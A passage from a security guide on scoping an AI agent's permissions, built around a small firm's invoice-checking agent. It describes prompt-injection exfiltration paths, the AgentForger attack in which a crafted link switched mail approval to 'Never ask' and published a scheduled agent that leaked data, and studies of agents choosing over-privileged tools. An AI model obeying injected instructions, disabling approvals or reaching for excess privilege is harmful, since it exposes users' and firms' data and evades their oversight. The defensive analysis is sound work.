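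The rules are also the same for every model. Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent with all three ingredients, but that claim is harder to defend for the best current models with every safeguard on. Removing a combination is still worthwhile when doing so has few drawbacks. When the drawbacks are serious, it is fair to ask how often the attack works and what the attacker would gain.

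Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how many uses the trifecta rules out. His examples of private data include invoices, and his examples of untrusted input include supplier documents, so the objection applies to this firm. Meta concedes that its rule fits some popular uses badly, such as background processes where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

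The Monday run is such a process, but the firm loses less than the objection suggests. The agent still does all the comparing, and the bookkeeper spends a few minutes on the drafts. An agent that had to answer hundreds of customers an hour couldn't work this way, so its owner would have to accept some risk or give it much less private data.

### Counting the invoice agent's paths

The path check becomes more definite if the firm counts. A path consists of one untrusted source, one private store and one outlet, so the number of paths is:

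paths = sources × stores × outlets

The same grant can appear in more than one column. With the settings it had at the beginning, the invoice agent had these:

| Untrusted sources | Private stores | Outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, because anyone can write to the mailbox | Mail, with the firm's correspondence | Mail, to any address |
| The folder, with invoices that staff downloaded | The drive, with prices and contract terms | The browser, through forms and addresses on any site |
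| The browser, on any public page or the portal | The folder, with other suppliers' invoices | |

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 paths. On one of them, a supplier emails an invoice with hidden text, the agent opens a competitor's contract on the drive, and then it visits a web address with the competitor's prices written into it. Another path uses only the mail connector: a stranger's message tells the agent to forward the firm's correspondence. The drive doesn't count as a source, because the firm's own staff wrote the contracts. If they start saving suppliers' drafts there, it becomes a fourth source and the count rises to 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

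The settings from the earlier sections don't remove any of the three sources or three stores from the table. The agent now has its own mailbox, but strangers still write to it and it still holds correspondence. The connected folder contains only invoices, but suppliers wrote them. The agent can still read the contracts, which are in a read-only shared drive.

The agent can send mail only inside the firm, so mail is no longer an outlet. The browser opens only the supplier's portal, where the agent's account can view invoices. That account may still include a form for messaging the supplier, because many sites let any user ask a question. That form is the only outlet left, and 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 paths lead to it.

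The firm can ask the supplier to remove this user's right to send messages. If the supplier can't, a staff member should collect the portal's figures, and the agent should not have browser access. Blocking the form leaves 3 × 3 × 0 = 0 paths.

This count omits one leak through the portal because it is so narrow. When the agent opens a page there, text in the page's address still reaches the supplier's server, and a dishonest supplier could in theory collect a competitor's price that way. A firm concerned about this can have the agent read the portal in a separate session with no access to mail, contracts or the invoice folder, and have a person type the amounts into the folder.

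The count is zero only when a column is empty, and outlets were the shortest column. Removing one outlet eliminates nine of the original 18 paths, while removing one source or one store eliminates six. If the firm added a chat connector that holds private conversations, that outside guests can write to and that can post to those guests, it would belong in all three columns. The original 18 paths would become 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. Even if the firm had already reached zero by emptying the outlet column, the connector would create 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 paths.

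These numbers count paths and don't measure probability. An attacker needs only one path, so the risk doesn't fall in proportion to the count. Going from 18 to 9 probably cuts the risk by much more than half, because stolen data could originally go to anyone on the internet and can now go only to one known supplier. The separate mailbox and narrower folder also help by leaving less to steal, without changing the count.

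### What can still go wrong at zero

Even when the agent can't send data outside the firm, an injection can still do harm inside it. It can make the agent report that an inflated invoice matches its contract or overwrite the comparison sheet with false figures. It can also put fraudulent bank details for a supplier into the agent's note, where they look as if the agent has verified them. The bookkeeper should therefore get bank details only from records that the agent can't change.

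Even if the agent can't send data out, she can do so by accident. The agent reads every supplier's contract before drafting replies to suppliers. A hidden instruction could lead it to quote a competitor's price in a draft, and she might send the draft without noticing the price. Checking that the disputed amount is correct won't catch this, so she also has to check that each draft mentions only the supplier it is for.

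Willison counts a link that a user might click as a way to communicate externally, because the address can carry data. A link in an internal note can therefore leak a contract price when she clicks it to "see the original invoice". The prompt should tell the agent to write notes without links. An injection could override that instruction, so she should also open invoices from the folder.

According to OpenAI's guide, approval of an outgoing message limits that message but doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop disclosure by another permitted path. The guide suggests looking for the "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing an agent can finish before somebody else has to make a decision. For the invoice agent at zero paths, that is a false report in the bookkeeper's inbox. The firm can accept that if she still compares the disputed amounts with the contracts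 and occasionally checks a few invoices that the agent reported as correct.

### Why reviews of single permissions miss combinations

Security researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. A firm may require one employee to approve an invoice and another to pay it, because a person with both permissions could approve and pay a fraudulent one. This rule is called separation of duty. A reviewer can't enforce it by looking at one permission at a time, because each permission is normal on its own.

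The number of combinations grows quickly. Reviewing five grants individually takes five reviews, but they also form 10 pairs and 10 groups of three. Ten grants form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. That is too many to review by hand, so it makes sense to sort grants into sources, stores and outlets instead.

An agent can also use its permissions to gain new ones. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) cites classic work by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman on whether someone could ever acquire a given right through a series of permitted steps. This is generally hard to decide unless the system restricts how rights can change. Listing an agent's current permissions is therefore much easier than working out which ones it could later acquire.

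Parisel argues that least privilege, which limits each identity's own permissions, isn't enough for agents because they can act through one another. Suppose the firm adds a second agent that reads the comparison sheet and pays every invoice marked "correct". The invoice agent has no permission to pay anyone, but whoever controls what it writes in the sheet now controls payments. A path check on either agent alone would miss this.

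To find such links, Parisel draws a graph with an arrow from agent *U* to agent *V* if *U* can write to something that *V* reads, or if the two can send each other messages. The arrow also needs a score at or above a threshold, θ, that the firm chooses. The score uses a distance between the resources the two agents handle:

distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources in a tree of the organisation. *F* is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. If the resources are in different departments, only the whole firm contains both, so *D* is 0 and the distance is between 0.5 and 1. If they are in the same department, *D* is at least 1 and the distance is at most 0.25. For a link through a shared resource, the score is the largest distance between anything *U* can write and anything *V* can read. An agent's "effective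 autonomy" includes the actions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

Following writes to reads is useful, but the scoring could miss an important link at this firm. Parisel suggests that a firm might set θ at the smallest distance that crosses a boundary between departments. With θ at 0.5, there would be no arrow between the invoice agent and the payment agent if everything they handle belongs to finance. Parisel leaves such local links to ordinary least privilege, yet a false invoice can cause a large loss without leaving the finance department. The paper is also a single-author preprint with an illustrative example, so it provides no evidence that the scores predict incidents. A small firm can skip the scoring and draw an arrow wherever one agent reads what another writes.

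### AgentForger

In 2026, Zenity Labs found an attack, which it called AgentForger, that created a new agent that worked for the attacker using the victim's existing permissions. It targeted OpenAI's builder for workspace agents, which sets up an agent from a conversation in ordinary language. According to Zenity Labs, the victim had to be logged in to ChatGPT, with access to workspace agents and at least one connector already authorised. The attacker sent the victim a link to the genuine ChatGPT site with instructions for the builder in the URL. The attack required nothing from the victim beyond a single click on the link.

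| What happened | Control that failed | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The builder opened and started following the attacker's instructions | The user's confirmation that the request was hers | The page submitted the text from the link by itself |
| The new agent received her existing connectors, including mail | The consent screen | She had already given consent, for her own work |
| The builder changed her mail connector from "Always ask" to "Never ask" | The default approval for write actions | The instructions that needed approval could also switch approval off |
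| The builder published the agent and gave it a set of hourly schedules | Her review before the agent went live | The builder went through the steps without waiting for her |
| The agent ran in preview | A trial without real effects | Preview used her real accounts and the new "Never ask" setting |
| The agent kept running and took new orders from the attacker's emails | A person who watches or approves | Nobody had started the runs, and no prompt appeared |

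Security engineers call the first of these faults cross-site request forgery. A link from elsewhere makes a signed-in browser send a valid request, which the site treats as the user's own. This normally causes one unwanted action, such as a changed password, but here it created an agent that could keep acting. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that 12 hourly schedules, set five minutes apart, let the attacker run the agent every five minutes, or 288 times a day.

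In Zenity's demonstration, the forged agent mapped the organisation's staff and projects. It found a board presentation mentioning planned layoffs, an export of employees' pay, and a database password posted in Slack, which it emailed to the attacker. It also messaged colleagues, asking them to log in on a page that the attacker controlled. They had reason to trust the message because it came from the victim's real Teams account.

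Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June. The Decoder says OpenAI removed the part of the address that carried the instructions, so instructions can no longer get in that way. Zenity had also named a second cause, that ordinary language could change approval settings and schedules, but neither account mentions a change to that.

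Zenity sells security for AI agents and uses AgentForger to advertise its products, so its description of the attack as a "forged insider" is partly marketing. But its technical account is specific, and OpenAI's quick fix supports it. Zenity names no victim outside its own demonstration, so the case is evidence that the attack was possible until 8 June, but not that criminals used it.

Both checks would have flagged the forged agent immediately. It read mail that outsiders could write, had access to private data in several services, and could send mail to anyone without approval. But there was no agent to check before the click. The attack relied on the victim's permission to build and publish agents, together with connectors she had authorised earlier. That permission belongs on the firm's list of grants, even though it gives no access to data by itself.

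OpenAI lets administrators decide who can use, build and publish workspace agents, and the attacker's link would have achieved little if it had gone to someone without permission to build them. Removing connectors that employees no longer used would have given the forged agent access to fewer accounts. If the mail administrator had limited who the account could send mail to, the agent couldn't have mailed results to the attacker, because the builder couldn't have changed that limit. A limit set by the agent's builder would have been much weaker, since in this attack the builder was working for the attacker.

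This flaw never affected the invoice firm, which uses Claude, but the firm can take the same precautions. Only the bookkeeper and the administrator may create or change unattended tasks. Where possible, the firm sets the limits that keep the path count at zero in the mail system, the drive and the supplier's portal, which the agent can't reconfigure. When somebody proposes a new connector, folder, site or agent, the administrator adds it to both tables before switching it on. If the addition would raise the path count above zero, the person who wants the new grant must name an outlet, source or store for the firm to remove in exchange.

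## Limiting access to a single task

On most Mondays the invoice agent has one message to send, a note to the bookkeeper about that week's invoices. But its permissions let it write to anyone in the firm about anything, because the token's scope covers sending in general and the limit on recipients covers a whole domain. Permissions like these are standing grants, which allow a kind of operation for as long as they last, whatever the agent is working on.

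The token also stays valid when the agent isn't working. If the Monday run takes 10 minutes, the agent uses its access for about 0.1% of the week, but a thief with a copy of the token could use it at any time.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from programming. A classic GitHub token with broad scope lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, on every project the token's owner can access. An agent that summarises the open issues of one project needs two of those tools, both read-only, on that project alone. A narrower token would fit this task, but the owner may next ask the agent to fix the code, which makes the broad token tempting.

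*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank transfer to show how a permission can be broader than the task. A user who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob can only approve transfers in general. The bank isn't told the amount or recipient she intended, so it would also accept a transfer of $5,000 to a stranger.

A bank could offer a narrower scope, such as one for transfers up to $500, but it would need a separate scope for every combination of limit and recipient. No scope could express "a quarter of my card balance", because nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an OAuth extension, can put an exact amount and recipient into an approval, but then each call needs its own approval, and people soon stop reading them.

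### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

Broad permissions matter more when agents use a more powerful tool than the job requires. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite evidence that, across 544 scenarios, six of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent picks a tool before trying a less powerful one that could also complete the task. Each scenario offers six simulated tools, three ordinary and three more powerful, any of which can do the job alone. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the ordinary personnel system, or write directly to the employee database and skip the usual checks.

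At first, the ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and the agent had up to five turns. The rate of over-privileged choices ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made these choices more common. GPT-5.2 chose an over-privileged tool five times on its first call, 13 times after trying one ordinary tool and 35 times after trying two.

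These simulations used older models, and every scenario included a powerful tool that the agent didn't need, so the rates don't predict how often a current agent would do this at work. The effect of errors is still a good reason to remove spare tools. If its drive connector fails, the invoice agent can't try a more dangerous way to reach the contracts unless it has another tool that can reach them.

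Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios in October on eight models, with each tool labeled by its level of privilege. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models mainly delayed using a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege. In the largest improvement, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. That is a big gain from a few words of text, but almost half the tasks were still not completed that way. The paper recommends using labels alongside enforcement, which seems right.

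### Permissions computed from the task description

One way to enforce a limit is to decide what the task needs before the agent starts. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests a system that works like this:

1. A fixed list sets the most that an agent in each department may have.
2. A classifier, in this case a small language model trained for the purpose, reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs.
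3. The system keeps the permissions that appear in both sets. It then removes one permission from any pair that company policy forbids, such as reading a database and making web requests.
4. The agent starts with the permissions that remain.

For the task "compare this week's invoices with the contracts", a good classifier would let the agent read mail and the drive but not send external email. The agent could not then email a supplier during that run, even if its department sometimes needs to.

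Noyan used 600 synthetic requests at a fictional company and kept 100 for testing. Noyan weighted each of the 15 permissions 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31. Compared with an agent that held all 15, the department lists alone removed 27.9% of this total, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%.

The measure is generous because it also counts permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the test, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier. At the settings used for the main comparison, Haiku withheld a needed permission from 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the trained model, but it granted an unnecessary permission to 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the trained model. Noyan had decided in advance that a version fit for deployment must withhold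 a needed permission from fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 90%. No version met both conditions.

Training the system took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Noyan expects each prediction to take well under a second, but the study didn't measure prediction time.

The study also didn't measure how many attacks the system stops, because every request in the data was legitimate. The firm doesn't have to trust the agent, but it has to trust the classifier and the software that issues credentials. The classifier is the weaker of the two, since hidden text in a task description can lead it to grant too much access. The Monday task is fairly safe from this because the bookkeeper wrote its prompt herself, but a request that includes a pasted email from a supplier isn't, because the email could contain hidden text.

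Even a correct prediction leaves the problem of the bank transfer. Permission to send external email still covers every recipient and any text.

### PAuth and the authorisation of single operations

Sharma and colleagues try to close that gap with a system called PAuth. Each service works out from the user's request exactly which calls it should receive. In their example, a user has a credit card from Citi and an account at another bank, Chase. She asks the agent to check the card balance and, if it is above $1,000, to pay off a quarter of it from the Chase account. PAuth handles the request in these steps:

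1. The user signs the text of the request, and both banks receive it.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program. The bank doesn't run this program, but uses it to derive the call it should expect. Chase expects a payment to the Citi card of a quarter of the balance, provided the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", a signed record of the value and the call that produced it.
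4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, divides it by four and makes the payment.
5. If an injection makes the agent request $301, or a different recipient, Chase asks the user about that payment.

After step 2, ordinary software does all the checking, so text that the agent reads later can't change which call Chase expects.

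The test set has 100 tasks, such as bank transfers, calendar entries and hotel bookings, and 634 calls that fall outside those tasks. The researchers made these calls by changing an amount or a recipient, using a tool the task didn't need or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 by having the service ask the user, so an inattentive user could still approve a bad call.

It let 71 of the 100 tasks through without asking when the researchers used the original wording. The other 29 were vague or referred to something elsewhere, such as instructions in a file. All 100 went through after the researchers rewrote the requests to include every detail, so the perfect score applies to requests that were already precise.

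The language model cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task for each service, so a task that involved three services would cost about 11 cents at most.

With PAuth, the services can assume that the agent is hostile, but each must trust its own model's translation and the other services' statements about their own data. Citi, for example, could lie to Chase about the balance. The user must read the request carefully before signing it, especially if the agent has rewritten it. An agent may replace "the third address in my contacts file" with an actual address to avoid a prompt later, and an injection could substitute the attacker's address.

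The services also receive the text of the request. If the invoice firm's task involved a supplier's portal, the supplier would see anything the bookkeeper had written in it about the supplier's competitors.

### Tracking where data came from

PAuth checks whether an operation follows from the request, while other designs check whether the operation's data may go where the agent is sending it. Surapani and colleagues argue that a secure system has to track both who delegated the authority and where the content behind an action came from.

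Google's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, are the best-known designs of this kind. In CaMeL, a model writes a program that carries out the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted content such as an invoice and returns values, such as the amount. As the program runs, the software tags each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a set of rules.

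If the invoice agent tries to email a supplier a price from a competitor's contract, the software refuses to send the message because the price has a tag that allows only the firm's staff to read it. An instruction hidden in an invoice can make the second model return a wrong amount, but it can't add a step to the program.

The firm has to trust the software that runs the program, the tags, and whoever wrote the rules, but not the model that reads the invoices. The mail service doesn't have to change anything.

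*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a gap in the tags, which follow data but not control. Suppose the program emails a supplier to request a discount only if a competitor charges less. The email contains no price, so it passes the check, but the supplier learns that a competitor is cheaper. *k* such yes-or-no messages could distinguish up to 2^*k* possible prices, so seven are enough for 128. The paper finds the same gap in FIDES.

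*CaMeLoT* (September 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the whole program before any of it runs. It treats a value as unsafe if the value's tag depends on something that can be known only during the run. The bookkeeper could then learn of a forbidden step when she saves the Monday task, before the agent has done half the work. Because the check is so cautious, it will probably reject some harmless programs.

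*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, which matters if the firm ever adds a payment agent. The extended version has the same gap in its tags as the original, so a value can keep its "trusted" tag even though an untrusted condition determined it.

Other tests gave more mixed results than PAuth's. *A2M* (2026) tested a defence modelled on FIDES with one language model, and 11% to 23% of attacks in three categories still succeeded. *ToolFence* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks that most of PAuth's test was built from, and found it significantly slower than simple filters because it has to write long programs. Rules can also block legitimate work. In one of the simplified agents that *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses, the tag check is secure only because it refuses every reply.

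### "Pay the invoices that look right"

All three designs rely on somebody stating a request or a rule clearly, but people often don't. Suppose the firm let its agent make payments, and the bookkeeper typed "pay the invoices that look right". Of the ten invoices waiting, eight match their contracts, one includes a fuel surcharge that its contract doesn't mention, and one matches its contract but gives new bank details. It isn't clear from the request what the agent should do about the last two.

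| Design | How the permission could be too wide | How it could be too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions from the task description | The agent may pay any amount to anyone | The agent may not open the contracts, because the request doesn't mention them |
| PAuth | The bank's model invents a meaning for "look right" that includes the false bank details | The bank asks about all 10 payments |
| Data-flow rules | A rule that accepts amounts and bank details from invoices lets all 10 through | A rule that rejects data from suppliers blocks all 10 |

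PAuth would probably ask the user, as it did for the vague requests in its test. Sharma and colleagues argue that a translation error will almost always cause an extra prompt, because a wrong rule is very unlikely to match an attacker's payment by chance. This argument is convincing for a precise request such as "send $100 to Bob", but weaker for "look right", because a model that interprets the phrase too broadly may produce a rule that covers a fraudulent invoice. Sharma and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the request is unambiguous, and suggest that the agent restate its interpretation for the user to confirm.

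*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends that agents notice when a harmless-looking request is ambiguous and return it to a person. It also recommends tighter limits on irreversible actions, such as financial trades and external emails. A payment belongs in that group. If the bookkeeper had asked for a list of the invoices that look right, the agent could reasonably have guessed what she meant, because a wrong guess would have wasted only a few minutes of her time.

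The firm can also make the request precise. After checking the agent's comparison, the bookkeeper could write "pay invoices 1041, 1042 and 1047, at the contract price, to the accounts in our supplier records". If services that sign their data provided the firm's contract and supplier records, a bank using PAuth could then expect exactly three payments. Data-flow rules would also allow these payments, because staff wrote the contracts and the supplier records. Permissions computed from the task description, however, would still let the agent pay anyone.

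By then, however, the bookkeeper has had to decide for herself which invoices are right. The permission only protects her decision from an agent that goes wrong afterwards.

### When a task needs more access partway through

Even a clear request may not identify everything the agent will need. For example, an invoice may refer to an amendment in a folder that nobody thought to include. If the permission is fixed at the start, the agent has to stop, and people who see this happen repeatedly will ask for broader permissions.

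In the proposal by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, the agent starts with little access and borrows more for a limited time. The longest loan depends on how powerful the permission is:

longest loan = *L* / *w*

*L* is a constant that the organisation chooses, and *w* is the weight of the permission. In the paper's example, *L* is 60 minutes, and the suggested weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The agent could therefore borrow read access for 60 minutes, write access for 20 and administrative access for just under seven. Each loan also uses part of a budget, and repeated requests use more of it.

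The software records what the agent has had access to during a session. Once a session has included both untrusted content and private data, the software won't grant the agent even temporary access to a way to send data out. This holds even if the agent no longer has access to the private data. Software can therefore enforce Meta's Rule of Two.

The proposal includes a simulation but no experiment, so nobody knows how often legitimate work would run out of budget. It also requires every route to the firm's data to go through the software that issues the loans, which a forgotten browser session would bypass.

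### What a firm can use now

Noyan and the researchers behind CaMeLoT have published their code, but a firm can't simply switch on any of these designs in Claude or ChatGPT. Products do offer simpler versions of some parts:

| Limit | Available in products | Still in research |
|---|---|---|
| Which services a task can use | A person picks the connectors for each task | Software picks the permissions from the task description |
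| What an action can contain | Fixed constraints, such as one permitted recipient domain | Values derived from the request, such as a quarter of a balance |
| How long access lasts | Short-lived tokens and temporary access that someone requests | Loans whose cost depends on what the agent already holds |
| Where data can go | Lists of sites for each task in Chrome's agent | Tags on each value |

GitHub comes closest to offering a permission limited to one task. According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, a GitHub App (a program with its own identity on the service) can get a token that expires after an hour and works only on named projects with chosen permissions. Someone still has to choose the projects and permissions, and the token would also work for any other task those permissions allow during that hour.

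A short expiry time also protects less than it appears to if the agent can keep renewing the token. It limits how long a thief can use a copy of the token itself, but does little against an injection during the run, when the agent has a valid token anyway.

Companies can also buy systems that grant an employee or program extra access for a limited time after an approval. Noyan points out that these systems don't derive the permissions from the task. Someone, or a fixed rule, has to approve the request without knowing exactly what the agent will do with the access. Needing a person's approval is also awkward for a run that starts at 7 on a Monday, when nobody may be available to give it.

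The invoice firm can get some of the benefit by keeping tasks separate. If the bookkeeper wants the agent to find a missing invoice from last year, she should start a new task while she is at her desk rather than add the archive to the Monday task. She gives the new task read access to the archive and no way to send mail, and disconnects the archive when she has the invoice.

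## Logging, reviewing and withdrawing access

One Monday, the agent's note to the bookkeeper includes new bank details for a supplier. She phones the supplier and learns that it hasn't changed banks. An outsider may have hidden the details in an invoice, or somebody with access to the agent may have rewritten its instructions. To find out which, she has to reconstruct:

- who or what started the run
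- whose accounts the agent used
- what it read
- what it changed or sent
- who or what approved each action
- who last altered its settings.

### What the products record

As of 29 April 2026, OpenAI logged the start and end of each workspace agent run, the agent's connector calls, changes to its triggers, and what it read from or wrote to its memory. Enterprise and Edu customers can export these logs, along with a record of every change to every agent.

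Enterprise customers can download transcripts of Claude sessions through the Compliance API, and Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* gives the details. Team and Enterprise customers can export events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records of software activity to a monitoring system. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Claude exports nothing until an administrator enters the address of a receiving system.

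| Question | OpenAI's logs (April 2026) | Claude's Compliance API (November 2026) | Cowork's OpenTelemetry export (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what started the run? | Run events and trigger changes | The session's owner, and sometimes who started it, but no task name or schedule | The user's account and email address |
| Whose account did the agent use? | Sign-in events for connectors | The user or agent that owns the session | The user's Claude account |
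| What did it read and change? | Connector calls, memory events and the agent's messages | Tool calls and the text they returned | Tool calls, with details only if an administrator turns on content capture |
| Who approved it? | Not in OpenAI's list of events | Not among the fields Anthropic describes | The user, an existing permission or the automatic check |
| Who altered the settings? | A record of every change to an agent | A separate feed of audit events | Not in Anthropic's list of events |

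The OpenTelemetry export has the most detail on approvals. When Auto mode's classifier evaluates an action, the event includes its verdict. Anthropic also lists two values for a check that produces no usable answer, and in both cases Cowork refuses the action. If the invoice agent finishes a run without sending its note, one of these values could explain why.

OpenAI's logs arrive too late to stop a fast attack. OpenAI aims to log 99% of events within 30 minutes, and AgentForger's schedules could start six runs in that time. The same event can also arrive twice, so a reviewer who doesn't remove duplicates by event ID might conclude that the agent sent a message twice.

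### Cowork's coverage during 2026

Sources disagree about whether a firm can audit Cowork because the answer changed during the year. In late March, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* said that Cowork activity didn't appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. It told customers who needed an audit trail not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

By August, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* had announced beta coverage for Enterprise customers. On 30 October, Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* listed Cowork on the web, desktop and mobile as covered, but still warned that OpenTelemetry doesn't replace audit logging for compliance. Claude Tag seems to have gained coverage too. Harmonic Security reported that the Compliance API didn't cover it, while Anthropic's November documentation includes it.

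Decisions can stay in force after the facts behind them have changed. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* says that the university disabled the product for all its users after a security and compliance review. The page is undated, so a reader can't tell whether the review came before or after the new logs.

Several gaps remained in November:

- The Compliance API isn't available on Team plans. A small firm on such a plan has the OpenTelemetry export and the list of past runs in Claude.
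- The documentation covers Cowork sessions on a user's computer, cloud sessions started on the web or a phone, and cloud runs of scheduled tasks. It doesn't list cloud sessions that someone starts in the desktop app, although the earlier announcement included that app. An administrator can start one and check whether it appears.
- The API doesn't return Claude Code's cloud sessions, including its scheduled tasks.
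- Deleting a cloud session also removes its transcript from the API.
- According to Anthropic's *Visibility*, the audit events and the transcripts of sessions on users' computers exist only for periods when the Compliance API was on. A firm that turns it on after an incident can't recover the earlier ones.

The transcripts leave out PDFs and images, including invoices in those formats, so a reviewer may not find the document that contained a hidden instruction. By default they also cut each tool result to 10,000 bytes, or roughly 1,600 words, which could exclude most of a long contract, though a reviewer can request up to about a megabyte. The firm's staff already keep original invoices where the agent can't reach them, and these now serve as evidence as well as backups.

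For scheduled tasks in the cloud, OpenTelemetry exports only metadata, even if an administrator has turned on content capture. The export omits details such as the names of a connector's server and tool, so the record of a run may show that a tool succeeded without showing whether it searched a mailbox or sent a message.

The mail service's log can fill that gap if it records messages and recipients. Harmonic Security calls the connected service's log the authoritative record for Claude Tag, and the same reasoning applies here.

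Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in transcripts, so a collection of transcripts is another store of private data. Few people should be able to open it, and the agent shouldn't be able to read it.

### Official guidance

On 1 May 2026, the United States' civilian cyber security agency announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), includes a scenario similar to that of the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted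 agent.

A log of permitted actions therefore won't reveal this kind of attack unless someone compares it with what the agent was supposed to do. The guidance recommends several controls that even a small firm can adopt:

- Keep a register of agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that aren't on it.
- Log changes to permissions as well as the agent's actions.
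- Put an expiry date on delegated access, and don't let agents change their own permissions.
- Keep agents from writing to logs, and have a person review any request to delete them.

The agencies illustrate the last of these with an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

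Other recommendations, such as requiring fresh cryptographic proof of an agent's identity before every privileged call, suit large organisations better. The agencies also want organisations to monitor an agent's internal reasoning, which Claude's transcripts never include. The invoice firm can manage without it because the tool calls and results usually show what happened, even though they don't show why.

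The hardest advice to follow is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The invoice agent can't pay anyone or write to outsiders, so its task is fairly low-risk, but the contracts it reads are confidential. If the firm followed this advice strictly, it would have to compare the invoices by hand. The guidance isn't law, and the firm can reasonably depart from it, but whoever approves the agent should record that decision and the reason.

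The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how organisations can make agents' logs tamper-proof and link each action to the person who authorised it. The paper, a February draft, proposes a project and sets no requirements. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that it drew over 600 formal responses. In November, NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, was still inviting comments on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

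A firm doesn't need to wait for the result. In a post based on those comments, NIST observes that identity management has had many of the same problems for decades.

### Surveys of agents that exceed their permissions

In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reported in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* that AI agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. In the past year, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent. The figures come from an online survey of 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Most of the products and settings described here have changed since then, and Cowork didn't yet exist.

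Zenity, the security company that found AgentForger, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, though the Alliance analysed the answers. The announcement doesn't give the wording of the questions or explain how the Alliance found its respondents. "Exceeding intended permissions" could mean that an agent got past a control, which calls for a software fix, or that it did something its settings allowed but nobody wanted, which calls for narrower access. A firm can't tell from the 53% figure which of these problems to expect.

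Only 8% said their agents never exceed their permissions. Zenity's chief executive describes such violations as routine for "9 in 10 organizations", which seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never". If the 53% and the 8% come from the same question, the other 39% gave an answer that the announcement doesn't report, and they may not know whether their agents exceed their permissions. The 53% is the better figure to quote, as a report of what these respondents believed.

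In a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, 65% reported an agent-related incident in the past year. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the survey had 418 respondents and that another company, Token Security, commissioned it. The difference between 47% and 65% isn't evidence of a rise, because the two surveys had separate samples and may have defined an incident differently.

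The findings about ownership are more useful to a firm setting up an agent. In the Zenity survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The second survey found that many agents keep their credentials long after anyone needs them. A third, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), found that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly separate agents' activity from people's. Giving each agent a named owner, an end date for its access and a separate account addresses these problems and takes very little effort.

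### A record for each grant

The invoice firm can keep its record in a spreadsheet with one row per grant. In late November 2026, it might look like this:

| Grant | Owner | Purpose | Account | Permitted actions | Last use | End date |
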